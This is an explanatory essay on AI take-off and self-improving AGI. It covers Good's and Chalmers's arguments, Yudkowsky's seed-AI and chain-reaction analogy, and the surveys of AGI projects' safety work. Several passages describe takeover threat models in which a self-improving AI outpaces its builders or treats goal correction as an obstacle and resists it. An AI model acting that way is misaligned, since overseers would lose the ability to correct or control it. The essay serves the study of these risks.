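# Take-off in self-improving AGI, and whether AGI projects plan for it

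## What take-off means and where the idea comes from

In artificial intelligence (AI), a take-off is the rise of AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it, driven at least partly by AI's own work on AI. A system that could take off differs from other software in that it can improve the part of itself that makes the improvements. A translation program does not get better at translating unless an engineer improves it. A program that wrote better translation programs would come closer, but it would not get better at writing programs.

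Take-off is mostly a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, because AI research is itself intellectual work. An AGI project is an organisation or research programme whose stated aim is to build AGI. These projects range from small academic designs to today's large laboratories. Since the late 1990s, critics have complained that most AGI projects do not plan for take-off, and builders have answered that it will come late, gradually or not at all.

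### Good's argument

The idea is about as old as the field. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Alan Turing predicting in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Self-improvement was also among the topics proposed for the 1956 Dartmouth conference (Hall 2007, *Self-improving AI*). The British statistician I. J. Good then described the mechanism, first in 1959 by Muehlhauser's dating. Three years later, Good (1962) imagined engineers who build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then one with that of "the baby Newton" for a small percentage more. They educate this last machine, teach it how it works and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. The small percentage assumes that extra intelligence adds little expense near the top of the human range,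 and much of the later argument depends on whether that is true.

The version that everyone quotes comes from Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that many writers date to 1965. As premises and conclusion it runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
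3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Therefore, if people build one ultraintelligent machine, an "intelligence explosion" will follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine before the year 2000, according to quotations collected by organism.earth. He was in favour of building one, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on doing so early. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, reprinted by The Decoder, includes that condition. Many later quotations stop just before it, although it is the part that gives builders something to plan for.

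Steps 1 to 3 are hard to dispute, but step 4 doesn't follow from them. A machine that can design a better machine may start a series of improvements, but such a series can go on forever and still add up to little. An explosion requires each improvement to be large enough and quick enough to sustain the next, and Good never states this as a premise.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument with its missing premise made explicit. He distinguishes AI of at least human level, AI+ (more intelligent than the most intelligent human) and AI++ (as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse). His premises are that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+. Each holds only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of will to go on, or active prevention. Good's reasoning supports the last step, from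 AI+ to AI++. If the first AI+ exceeds its maker by some amount δ, and every machine after it builds a successor at least δ better than itself, then enough repetitions will produce AI++.

The repetitions depend on an assumption that Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He thinks denying it may be an opponent's most promising move. In his example of how it could fail, a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5% in the one after, and so on. Each generation would improve on the last, but the gains would level off at about 21% above the starting point, so there would be no explosion. The thesis could also fail because intelligence has a ceiling, or because more intelligent systems aren't reliably better designers. But Chalmers notes that it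 only has to hold for one kind of system that people can build, and only for the number of steps (a hundred, say) it takes to reach AI++.

John von Neumann had already described a similar idea in terms of a threshold. He wrote that below a certain critical size, automata that build other automata produce worse and worse ones, and that above it the process "can become explosive". *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) places this passage beside Good's. Good's argument works for machines above the threshold but gives no way to tell where the threshold is.

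The speed of improvement is separate from its size. In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, later the best-known advocate of planning for take-off, offered a calculation that Chalmers quotes. It assumes that computing speed doubles with every two years of work as the workers experience time. Once AIs do the work, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one because the workers now run twice as fast, and the third takes six months, so all the doublings together take four years. If intelligence also rises by 10% at each doubling, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within those four years. The literal result is physically impossible, as Chalmers says, and Yudkowsky later dropped the argument from hardware trends. But if each generation still brought a 10% gain and always took two calendar years, because a factory or a long training run set the pace, the machines would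 reach only about 2.6 times their starting level after twenty years. The gain per generation is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the generation time, which is the time it takes to get from one AI system to the improved system that replaces it in the work.

Chalmers has a version of the argument for readers who object to treating intelligence as a single quantity. It starts with any capacity that amplifies itself, as programming ability would if better programmers wrote programs that were better programmers still. If some other capacity that people care about rises along with the first, then it explodes when the first does. This version is more modest and more useful, because one can ask which abilities rise with the self-amplifying one. Chalmers finds such a link more plausible for doing science than for being happy.

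### The vocabulary

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI improves AI and the improved AI is better at making the next improvement. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough to compress years of AI progress into months or less. Recursive self-improvement can therefore occur but fall well short of an explosion, as in the case that levels off at 21%. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky treats an explosion as a question of how much cognitive ability a system gains, and how fast it grows, when it reinvests the ability it has in getting smarter.

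A take-off is hard if it lasts days to months and soft if it lasts years to decades. *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on LessWrong, the internet forum where much of this debate took place, says a hard take-off could last only minutes. It also says a take-off might be soft because the learning algorithm demands more than the available hardware can provide, or because the AI has to wait for feedback from the real world.

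A seed AI, Yudkowsky's term, is a program that begins below human level and is designed from the start to understand and rewrite itself. Chalmers grants that self-improvement could in principle begin below human level, but he sees no clear example of a system that could do it. Yampolskiy speculates that the minimum is about human intelligence, then adds that even this may be too little, since humans have their own source code, DNA, and don't understand how it produces their minds.

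### Learning, self-modification and improving the improver

Plenty of ordinary software changes itself or gets better with use, so it matters which changes count. Yampolskiy sorts them into three levels.

A program can modify its own code without becoming any better. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite themselves with every copy to escape detection, but each copy does the same thing.

Self-improvement, which Yampolskiy also calls weak self-improvement, makes a program better at its task without changing the method of improvement. Ordinary machine learning is an example, as are genetic algorithms, which breed and select candidate solutions against a fixed measure of fitness. The component that optimises is separate from the one being optimised. Early gains come easily, but later ones are smaller and rarer, and the program seldom becomes fundamentally more capable.

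At the level of recursive self-improvement, a system "gets better at getting better". Theories of this level usually start from *self-reference*, a program's ability to refer to and work on itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Yudkowsky with the key distinction that the system must increase its capacity to improve, not just its score on some task. Yampolskiy applies this test strictly. Buying more memory makes a system run better but doesn't make it better at improving itself, whereas inventing a faster kind of memory might qualify. In 2015 he knew of no working software that passed this test.

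His definition also requires a truly recursive system to escape diminishing returns, with each round of improvement more substantial than the last. That makes an explosion true by definition and leaves no name for a system that improves itself for a while and then stops. His own best example is such a system: a program that speeds up other programs, run on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more the gain is zero. Unlike a spam filter, this improver does improve itself, but it still stops. It's better to call any process in which the improver improves itself "recursive", and to treat how much it improves as something to find out.

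### A loop in a program and a loop in a laboratory

The loop can sit in two quite different places, and what a project would have to do about take-off depends on which.

Seed AI puts self-improvement inside one program. The strictest design is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a more practical design. An earlier system, the DGM, rewrites its own code to become a better programmer, but a fixed routine written by its human designers reads the past results and decides what the system should work on next. This routine is only a partial bottleneck, because as the DGM becomes a better programmer, it also gets better at carrying out changes to its own code. A hyperagent removes the bottleneck by combining the part that does tasks and the part that proposes improvements into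 one program that can change any of its own code.

Addressing take-off in a loop of this kind is therefore a design choice, because someone has to decide before the program runs whether it can rewrite its improvement routine. Yampolskiy adds other decisions: whether the program's goals and the module that checks its changes must stay fixed from one generation to the next, and whether the program can improve up to a set level, then pause and wait for instructions.

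In automated AI research, AI systems do the research and engineering that produce their successors. A laboratory's current model might write much of the training code for the next one, propose experiments and produce practice data, all without modifying itself. When the successor is ready, staff replace the current model with it, and the next round starts with a more capable model. Eric Drexler described a loop of this kind in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and contrasted it sharply with self-improvement inside a single opaque agent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that recursive improvement can run through an arrangement of AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers without any program rewriting itself.

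In that laboratory, addressing take-off is an organisational choice. Managers decide how much compute (the hardware and running time used to train AI, run it and test research ideas) the AI researchers may use, and which of their changes a person must read first. They also set the generation time by deciding whether a new model starts on its successor the day it is ready or after two months of tests. None of these decisions appear in the model's code, so a programmer could not tell from the code whether the laboratory had dealt with take-off.

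Whether AI research shared between people and AI systems counts as "self-improvement" depends on who does the work. Yampolskiy allows for an "indirect" form in which people and AI systems improve AI together, but he did not count the practice of 2015 as self-improvement because the scientists were not getting smarter. This objection weakens as the scientists do less, but it still has some force. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that AI doing a growing share of research is not yet evidence of a sustained loop, because the improvements from one round have to raise the capacity for the next. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists several ways this could happen, from better model designs to better training data, and calls the process poorly understood.

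People are now working on both kinds of loop, but the large companies are working on the laboratory loop. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) describes a start-up named Recursive that advertises "safe, self-improving superintelligence". It also reports the resignation of Jacob Coxon, formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic, who accused both companies of racing towards the same thing.

### When, how fast and who leads

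Much of the disagreement about take-off comes from treating three separate questions as one: when AGI will arrive, how fast it will improve afterwards, and whether one project will pull ahead of the rest.

When human-level AI arrives is a separate question from how fast AI improves afterwards. Chalmers, writing in 2010, would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Yet he thought it reasonable to expect the steps after it within years, and settled on "within decades" only to be cautious. Similarly, the failure of Good's forecast for the twentieth century counts against his sense of timing, but not against his argument about what happens next. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, a LessWrong post, argues that "slow" and "fast" lead people to confuse how smooth the rise is with how soon it comes, and recommends "hard" and "soft"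 or "sharp" and "smooth" instead.

Speed and leadership are harder to separate, and LessWrong's own entry doesn't separate them, since it defines a hard take-off as a "local" increase in capability as well as a quick one. A head start of one week may be decisive if the take-off lasts three days, but hardly matters if it lasts ten years. Still, a soft take-off doesn't guarantee that rivals stay level. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical cases that a single project could gain enough of an advantage in one to take over the world. By soft he meant something like the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, or one to ten years if the original took a century. Within a few months he found an important flaw in one of his main arguments, and he acknowledged it and offered a repaired version in *Review of Soft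 Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. It is therefore still unclear how likely one project is to break away in a soft take-off, and a builder who expects AGI to improve gradually can't assume that none will.

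## The charge that AGI projects ignore take-off

Eliezer Yudkowsky spent some fifteen years building the case behind this charge, and he began as a rival builder. In 1998 he was defending forecasts about a self-improving AI that he had designed himself. By 2013 he was treating the speed of such an AI's rise as an open research problem. Arranged as steps, his case runs like this:

1. A system that improves the part of itself that makes improvements can grow along a different curve from a system that only people improve.
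2. A design that could profit from this differs from a design meant to reach human ability directly.
3. Such a system would have no reason to stay near human ability for long.
4. Once it has risen past that level, people may have neither the time nor the means to correct its goals.
5. So its builders have to settle its goals before the rise begins.

Some of these steps are much stronger than others, and the charge can survive the loss of the weaker ones.

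### Improving the improver

Step 1 goes back to an exchange between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who had asked what Yudkowsky based his estimates of very fast growth on, if not on analogy with earlier cases of growing intelligence. Yudkowsky (1998) replied in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, a post to the Extropians mailing list, that evolution and the people it improves are two separate processes. They would remain separate even if people took control of their own genetics and began improving the process that improves them. A seed AI would be a single process that improves itself. Nature contains no example of this, so he thought one couldn't settle how a seed AI would behave from the history of other growing systems.

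He expected "sharp snaps and bottlenecks". If each gain in intelligence makes the system efficient enough to sustain the next gain, the system improves rapidly until it reaches a hard problem. Otherwise, it stops improving until people rewrite it or give it more computing power. On this view, progress is slow and steady only while people are driving it from outside.

That either-or overlooks a third possibility. Each gain might be just enough to sustain the next, and progress would then be slow but need no outside help. He also told Hanson that this was no time to reason by analogy, and then relied on the sudden rise of the Cro-Magnons and on the history of AI research, which he saw as a few big wins among many failures. But he didn't claim to be certain, and he expected a long period of adding computers and adjusting code before any sudden jump.

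Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, distinguished weak self-improvement, where the improver stays the same, from the strong kind he expected of a seed AI. Human culture is his main example of the weak kind. Each piece of knowledge makes the next one easier to acquire, so knowledge grows exponentially, but the brains that acquire it have hardly changed.

Human history therefore gives no upper limit on how fast a seed AI could grow, and Yudkowsky pointed out that it gives no lower limit either. Human culture grew because an already powerful intelligence was working on it, whereas a young seed AI would be a weak intelligence working on itself. In the early stages its programmers would make nearly all the progress, and their improvements would only occasionally lead the AI to make a further one. This makes the theory hard to test, because one would see a long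 period of little growth whether or not a take-off was coming.

The curve turns upward, if it does, when the AI can find the next improvement without its programmers. Yudkowsky compared this to climbing a ladder. The AI makes all the improvements it can see from one rung, and it climbs further only if they have made it intelligent enough to reach the next rung, where it can see more. He also compared it to a row of dominoes, where the number that fall depends much more on the spacing between them than on the size of the first.

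In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson offered Douglas Engelbart as a historical test. Engelbart set out in 1962 to have a team build computer tools that would help it build better tools. The team produced the mouse and a working hypertext system, but lost most of its funding in the early 1970s without having displaced much of anything. Yudkowsky replied that the important factor was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own workings or changes its structure. He argued that human brains had enough of it to take over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. The distinction is reasonable, since a mouse doesn't make its inventor any cleverer. But nobody had a way of measuring recursivity in advance, so any failed attempt can be called insufficiently recursive after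 the fact.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky called the missing quantity k. He took the letter from the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942. There, k was the average number of new neutrons that resulted from each neutron in the reactor. A reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after twenty-eight minutes.

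The doubling took two minutes only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of short-lived fission products. With the same k from prompt neutrons alone, the shorter time between generations would have made the reaction double every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. An AI could improve slowly through new chip factories, or quickly by rewriting its software or getting more servers. Yudkowsky's hard take-off requires a k well above 1 for the quick kind of improvement.

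He compared that scenario with two others. In an "intelligence fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more effort, so reinvestment soon stops being worthwhile. In an "intelligence combustion", which he attributed roughly to Hanson, k stays slightly above 1 and AI speeds up the whole world economy gradually. He gave two arguments for the explosion. First, evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence don't seem to require exponentially growing effort. Second, people got all their returns from farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could reinvest its gains in both size and speed.

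Yudkowsky himself called the comparison of evolutionary periods incredibly oversimplified. The point about reinvestment is better because it rests on something that an AI could do and people never could, but it doesn't establish how much the AI would gain. Step 1 is therefore sound as long as it is taken to mean only that the curve *can* be different.

### Designing for self-improvement

A seed AI needs parts that an ordinary AI project would have no reason to build. Yudkowsky wanted it to have a sense for code, as people have a sense of sight. He compared human programmers to blind painters who put down one dot at a time. He also wanted any intelligence the system had, however slight, to help run and rebuild its own parts. Yudkowsky listed the stages of understanding that it would have to go through:

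- It can tidy its code without changing what the code does, as existing compilers do.
- It can recognise that two different pieces of code serve the same purpose.
- It can invent a new algorithm and test whether it helps.
- It has a concept of intelligence and can trace it all the way down to particular lines of its own source code.

A project that aims directly at human ability can skip this list. Yudkowsky thought that AI researchers mostly reused methods that worked on their own and gave immediate results, such as search trees and neural networks. He gave Eurisko, an earlier program that modified its own rules, as an example of what they did not reuse.

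Two of his other claims in the same work weaken this step. First, he says self-improvement is no shortcut, because a system needs a good deal of general intelligence before it can usefully improve itself. A project that is only trying to build general intelligence is therefore doing much of a seed AI builder's work without meaning to. Second, he wrote that if people can build an AI as intelligent as themselves, it would be "the height of biological chauvinism" to insist that it could never learn to improve its own source code, since people had already done so. This argument applies to any AI of human ability that can access its code, whether or not anyone designed it as a seed, so a design aimed directly at human ability might still take off, only later.

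### Passing the human level

In support of step 3, Yudkowsky argues that it would be too much of a coincidence for AI to stop at the human level. People are the first minds clever enough to ask the question, not the best that evolution could ever make. An AI could improve through faster hardware, more hardware or better software, and it would stall at human ability only if all these routes closed at that point.

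Over about five million years of evolution, the prefrontal part of the human brain grew to roughly six times the size expected in a primate. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, it grows sixfold in 3.9 years. Yudkowsky granted that intelligence depends more on software than on hardware, but he still found the contrast impressive.

The coincidence argument shows that AI probably won't stop at the human level, but not that it will pass through that level quickly. A child doesn't stop growing at exactly four feet but still spends months close to that height. Yudkowsky admitted in 2002 that he had no idea where open-ended self-improvement begins or how fast progress would be afterwards. He concluded that nobody had grounds to *expect* a long stay in the human range, which is a weaker claim than a forecast of a short one. It may still be enough to support the charge, because a builder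 who is counting on several years with AI of roughly human ability needs some reason to expect them.

### Why the goals come first

Yudkowsky didn't think that a hard take-off had to be a disaster. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* he wrote that whether an AI's great power is good or bad depends strictly on its goals, and so perhaps on whether its programmers had solved what he called the Friendly AI problem. He had already corrected Hanson's use of "Friendly" in 2008, telling him that a mind more powerful than all its rivals could still be Friendly if it didn't run around killing people or telling them what to do.

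If the outcome depends entirely on an AI's goals, it matters a great deal when people can still change them. Fermi could pull out his reactor's control rod a few inches at a time, watch the counters, and push it back in, because he understood neutrons. Yudkowsky thought that nobody understood cognitive algorithms nearly so well. Unlike uranium, a capable AI with goals of its own would also treat such a control as an obstacle and look for a way around it, unless its goals prevented this.

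So there are two reasons to settle an AI's goals in advance: it may improve too quickly for its builders to correct them, and it may resist correction. Only the first requires a hard take-off. If an AI took ten years to get far beyond people but blocked every attempt to change its goals, its builders still couldn't correct them. A slow rise would, however, let builders find mistakes in weaker versions that couldn't yet stop them from making changes. A builder who expects a soft take-off can therefore expect more chances to get the goals right, but can't assume that the last version will accept a correction.

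### Dead ends and missing plans

In 2002 Yudkowsky found AI researchers unwilling to talk about any of this. Earlier researchers had promised human-level AI and failed to deliver it, so even the few who still discussed general intelligence wanted to achieve it first and talk about human equivalence later. He summarized their attitude as "As for transhumanity, forget it." He replied that people who work towards something presumably think success would be good, and that critics may ask them to defend this belief immediately, whether AI is five years away or fifty.

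This charge combines two accusations. The first is that projects are working on a dead end because their designs could never take off. The second is that projects build designs that might take off and have no plan for it. Critics often make both together, but both can't be true of the same design, because a design that can't take off needs no plan for take-off. The second accusation therefore applies only to designs that can take off, or where nobody knows whether they can.

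In the case of automated AI research, answering one accusation can lead to the other. A critic who looks only at the program might call a language model a dead end because it can't modify its own code. If the builders answer that the model helps to produce its successor, they admit that they need a plan for take-off.

Most builders can't be sure whether their design will take off. A builder who is 90% confident that it never will still has a 10% chance of take-off to plan for, and if the design does take off, it will be late to start planning.

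The two accusations also call for different remedies. The remedy for a dead end is to add self-improvement, and the remedy for a missing plan is to write one or hold back until there is one. A project that only added self-improvement would go from harmless to dangerous. In 2002 Yudkowsky was arguing for seed AI as well as complaining of silence about its consequences. He said he was pursuing it himself because he thought civilisation would need more than human intelligence to survive.

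An exchange from 2008 illustrates the accusation that a project has no plan for take-off. Hanson had imagined a company called UberTool that secretly improves its own tools until it can dominate most industries. In a comment collected by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky said he would distrust such a company if it talked about discounted cash flows and return on investment, because people who truly believed they were about to take over the world economy would surely behave differently. One can test an AGI project the same way, by comparing what its leaders expect their system to become with how they are preparing for it.

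### What the surveys of AGI projects found

The claim that projects neglected take-off is also factual, and for a long time nobody had counted the projects. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, was the first to try, in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017). He found 45 active projects, most of them in universities or companies. The academic projects tended to describe their aim as advancing knowledge and were less likely than the corporate ones to be active on safety.

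Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated the exercise with a wider search in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. They searched the AGI field's journal and conference proceedings, the web, and databases of companies and open-source code, and followed up suggestions from readers of the earlier survey. A project counted as active if it had shown any public sign of activity between 2018 and 2020, even if it had since disbanded. Projects that worked only on deep learning, the method behind today's large models, counted only if they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. Otherwise they would have far outnumbered the rest.

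This gave 72 projects in 37 countries. The rise from 45 is almost entirely the result of better searching. When the researchers applied the new method to 2017, they found 70 projects for that year. Of those, 57 were still active in 2020, along with 15 new ones.

Fitzgerald and colleagues classified the 72 projects by their approach to safety. A project was "active" if it had dedicated efforts on AGI safety, "moderate" if it acknowledged the issues but had no such efforts, "dismissive" if it argued that the concerns were mistaken, and "unspecified" if public sources didn't settle the matter. Most were not active, and some were openly dismissive, though others put significant emphasis on safety. The researchers concluded that most projects were not dealing adequately with AGI safety, and that academic projects in particular had done relatively little.

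That supports the critics on safety in general, but it is much weaker evidence about take-off, because the researchers never recorded whether a project expected its system to improve itself or had prepared for that. Their literature review describes Barrett and Baum's model of how a self-improving AI might cause a catastrophe. In that model, someone has to create the seed AI, and people then have to fail to contain it, fail to give it safe goals and fail to deter it. The researchers could have checked each project's plans for take-off against those conditions.

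The safety categories don't measure whether a project considered take-off. A project that took care over robots injuring people but thought take-off was nonsense would count as active if it had a dedicated safety effort, and as moderate if it merely acknowledged the problem, because the coding rules didn't downgrade a project for dismissing other people's concerns if it had some of its own. So the number of active projects may overstate how many were thinking about take-off. The categories could also miss projects that were. The researchers relied on published information, found mostly through English-language searches, and their overview groups the projects that published nothing about safety with the dismissive ones, so a team with a careful private plan would appear there as not engaged.

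A count of projects also gives each one the same weight. He4o, a project on the code-sharing site GitHub, counts as much as DeepMind, even though the largest project had over 100 times the staff of the smallest. If the worry is that some project will build AGI, what the few largest projects were doing about safety matters more than the share of all projects that engaged with it. Neither survey provides evidence about the dead-end accusation, which would require examining the projects' designs.

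Both surveys are now out of date. The four largest projects in 2020 were DeepMind, OpenAI, and two attempts to simulate the brain, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The list describes OpenAI as having both nonprofit and for-profit parts, and it doesn't include Anthropic. The surveys can show that the critics had some reason to complain at the time, but judging current projects requires newer evidence.

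### A take-off from a different design

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the brain, has recently made a bold version of the charge. In *Foom & Doom 1* ("foom" is a nickname for a hard take-off), Byrnes (2025) still expects something close to the scenario that Yudkowsky made famous, in which a small team with little hardware builds a superintelligence (an AI much better and faster than people at figuring things out in almost every field) before the world notices. Unlike most people in AI safety, he doesn't think large language models will ever become superintelligent. He estimates that over 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance treat those models as the path to superintelligence.

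He thinks instead that there is a fairly simple core of intelligence that language models lack and that the human brain has. The outer layer of the brain, the cortex, is in his view a more or less uniform learning system, built from a small genome. The same brain design that evolved on the savannah went on to invent farming and rockets without modification. So a learning method with that kind of power exists, and nobody yet knows how it works. When somebody finds out, he expects the following:

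- Training an AI of human ability will take perhaps a thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. At the price that one commenter gives for computing, that would cost about $13,000.
- Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of research will take it the rest of the way to superintelligence. The authors of the scenario *AI 2027*, who start from language models, put this at millions of person-years.
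- The whole passage from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence will last two years at most, and possibly no time at all, if a single training run covers the distance.

The take-off Byrnes expects needs little recursive self-improvement. He thinks an AI good enough to do excellent AI research would already be good at nearly everything else, so the critical part of the take-off would be over and self-improvement would only shorten the last stretch. He disagrees with Yudkowsky on this, and he also directs the charge at different people. He worries most about researchers who publish small experiments with alternatives to language models. Many of them describe their work as making AI more robust or controllable, and he thinks they are sincere but mistaken. He expects tens of thousands of people and groups to be able to train a superintelligence once the method is out, so governments would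 gain only a little by monitoring the giant data centres. On his view, a large laboratory could have a thorough plan for its language models and still have none for the take-off that actually happens.

The best reply is the first comment under the post, by someone another commenter calls Ryan. He argues that before anyone has the complete method, someone will have a worse version that needs far more computing power. People will run this version on large clusters because it will first become useful there. They may also combine it with language models, which would smooth the change further. He expects someone to use a much bigger cluster to train a system that can automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

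Ryan doesn't think a simple core guarantees rapid development. The core of a modern language model could be explained in thirty pages, but it took years of research to get from there to today's systems. He also disputes Byrnes's favourite comparison, AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned from scratch. Byrnes says that it is hard to get such a program to the level of a skilled player, but that going from there to a strongly superhuman level takes very little extra. Ryan estimates that the second step takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power, with each tenfold increase adding 2 to 4 standard deviations of human skill at Go. For AI in general, he expects a tenfold increase to add only about 1.2 standard deviations around the level of the best humans. If that lower rate held all the way from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one, the second step would take nearly 40,000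 times as much computing power.

Another commenter argues from evolution. Natural selection works by small steps, each of which has to be useful by itself, so the brain's method probably consists of many separate inventions. Researchers who found half of them should already have something that works. This is a good point, though a third commenter partly answers it. Engineers who copy a finished steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that moves until they add the last piece, even though the people who first developed it built a series of cruder engines that all worked.

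Byrnes accepts that the new AI will work badly before it works well. His claim is only about the gap between the first impressive result and superintelligence, where "impressive" means doing things that language models can't. In July 2026 he added that improvements in language models accumulate slowly largely because the models depend on huge amounts of data and computing power, so this slowness wouldn't carry over to the new AI.

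This defence makes the take-off sharp partly by measuring it from the point at which a rival design first impresses people. The better language models become, the more a rival must do to reach that point, and the less progress remains afterwards. The starting point isn't arbitrary, though, because investors, regulators and most researchers would start to take notice at about then, and the remaining time is the warning they would get. Ryan's reply is strongest against the idea that nobody will have run anything powerful before that point. An inefficient early version on a large cluster could well do things that language models can't, some time before the efficient version exists.

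What a project should prepare depends on whether Ryan or Byrnes is right. If Ryan is right, the first dangerous version will run on a large cluster, where its owners can test it and decide whether to continue. If Byrnes is right, the work on goals has to happen while the new design still looks like a toy, because almost no time will be left once it stops looking like one. He thinks a deliberate slowdown at that point could gain months at most, and only for a group that was far ahead and had kept its method secret.

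## The answer that take-off will come late or gradually

Ben Goertzel expects plenty of warning before a take-off. He has spent much of his career on the kind of project that worries Byrnes, a small one with its own design and published code. His project, OpenCog, got some of its first money in 2008 from the Singularity Institute for AI, which Yudkowsky had helped to found, and for a while Goertzel held the title of Director of Research at the institute. In 2010, people who shared the institute's views told him on his blog that they hoped OpenCog would fail so that he wouldn't kill everybody.

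### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, replied to them. The Scary Idea is that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very likely end the human race. He couldn't find the argument for it written out anywhere, so he put it together himself from things he had heard and read:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people.
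2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would probably soon drift into having little respect for them.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, a hard take-off is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless the AGI had a provably friendly design, a hard take-off will very likely produce a system that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

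He found the first premise reasonably plausible and agreed much less with the rest. On the third, he thought a hard take-off was possible and declined to estimate the odds. But he thought a hard take-off was very unlikely until some system had obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be somewhat gradual.

That leaves time to learn from weaker systems, and Goertzel's plan relied on having that time. Researchers would make artificial toddlers, laboratory helpers, game characters and robot butlers, and study how they think and how they behave morally. They would use the results to develop a theory of AGI and its ethics. Humanity would wait for this theory before deciding together whether to build something capable of a hard take-off, to pause, or to build an "AGI Nanny" that guards people against dangerous technology. He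 didn't think a proof of safety was a real alternative. It would require turning "safe" into a mathematically exact goal, and any proof about a physical machine would depend on physics that might later change. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that he thought might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical.

Goertzel put the third point more bluntly in a comment that LessWrong readers then argued about. He wrote that the first human-level AGIs wouldn't be smart enough to rewrite themselves into something vastly more intelligent. He said that only people associated with the institute thought a toddler-level AGI had a meaningful chance of doing it.

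Goertzel's critics replied that he was reasoning from human development. Neither a toddler nor an adult can redesign its own brain, but an AGI would have source code, which is much easier to read than neurons. Computer programs could already do some things with code better than people. So an AGI might match a toddler by some measures and far exceed an adult by others, and nobody could tell from the label "toddler-level" whether it could improve itself. Language models have since turned out to be uneven in this way. They could write working programs before they could reliably count the letters in a word. The objection shows that general ability is a poor guide to when self-improvement starts. But it doesn't show that a program that handles code well also understands how that code produces intelligence, which is the understanding Goertzel thought an early AGI would lack.

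Another critic argued that an AGI doesn't need superhuman insight, only the skill of a good human programmer, faster speed and plenty of hardware. Goertzel conceded most of this. He strongly suspected that a hard take-off would be extremely likely once an AGI reached the level of a smart human computer scientist, unless its makers had given it goals that worked against such a take-off, though he said he had no compelling argument for this. He and Yudkowsky therefore both think a hard take-off may well follow human-level AGI, but they disagree about how much people will have learned by then.

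### Whether the lessons carry over

In *Superintelligence*, a review of Nick Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) agreed with Bostrom that radically superhuman AGI would follow human-level AGI sooner than many experts expected. Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level AGI in 2029 and radically superhuman AGI in 2045, but Goertzel thought the gap would be significantly less than sixteen years. He also agreed that a human-level AGI with friendly goals would probably end up with different ones if it could modify itself freely.

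This is a problem for anyone who wants to learn about safety by watching early systems, because an early AGI's good behaviour is weak evidence about a later one that no longer shares its goals. Goertzel replied that people will build and teach the first AGIs, so neither they nor their descendants will be random picks from all possible minds. He hoped that an AGI that was cooperative by nature would stay open to correction even if its explicit goals changed. He is right that the random-mind argument doesn't apply to AGIs that people have taught, but their descendants could inherit much from those teachers and still lose the particular thing people wanted them to keep.

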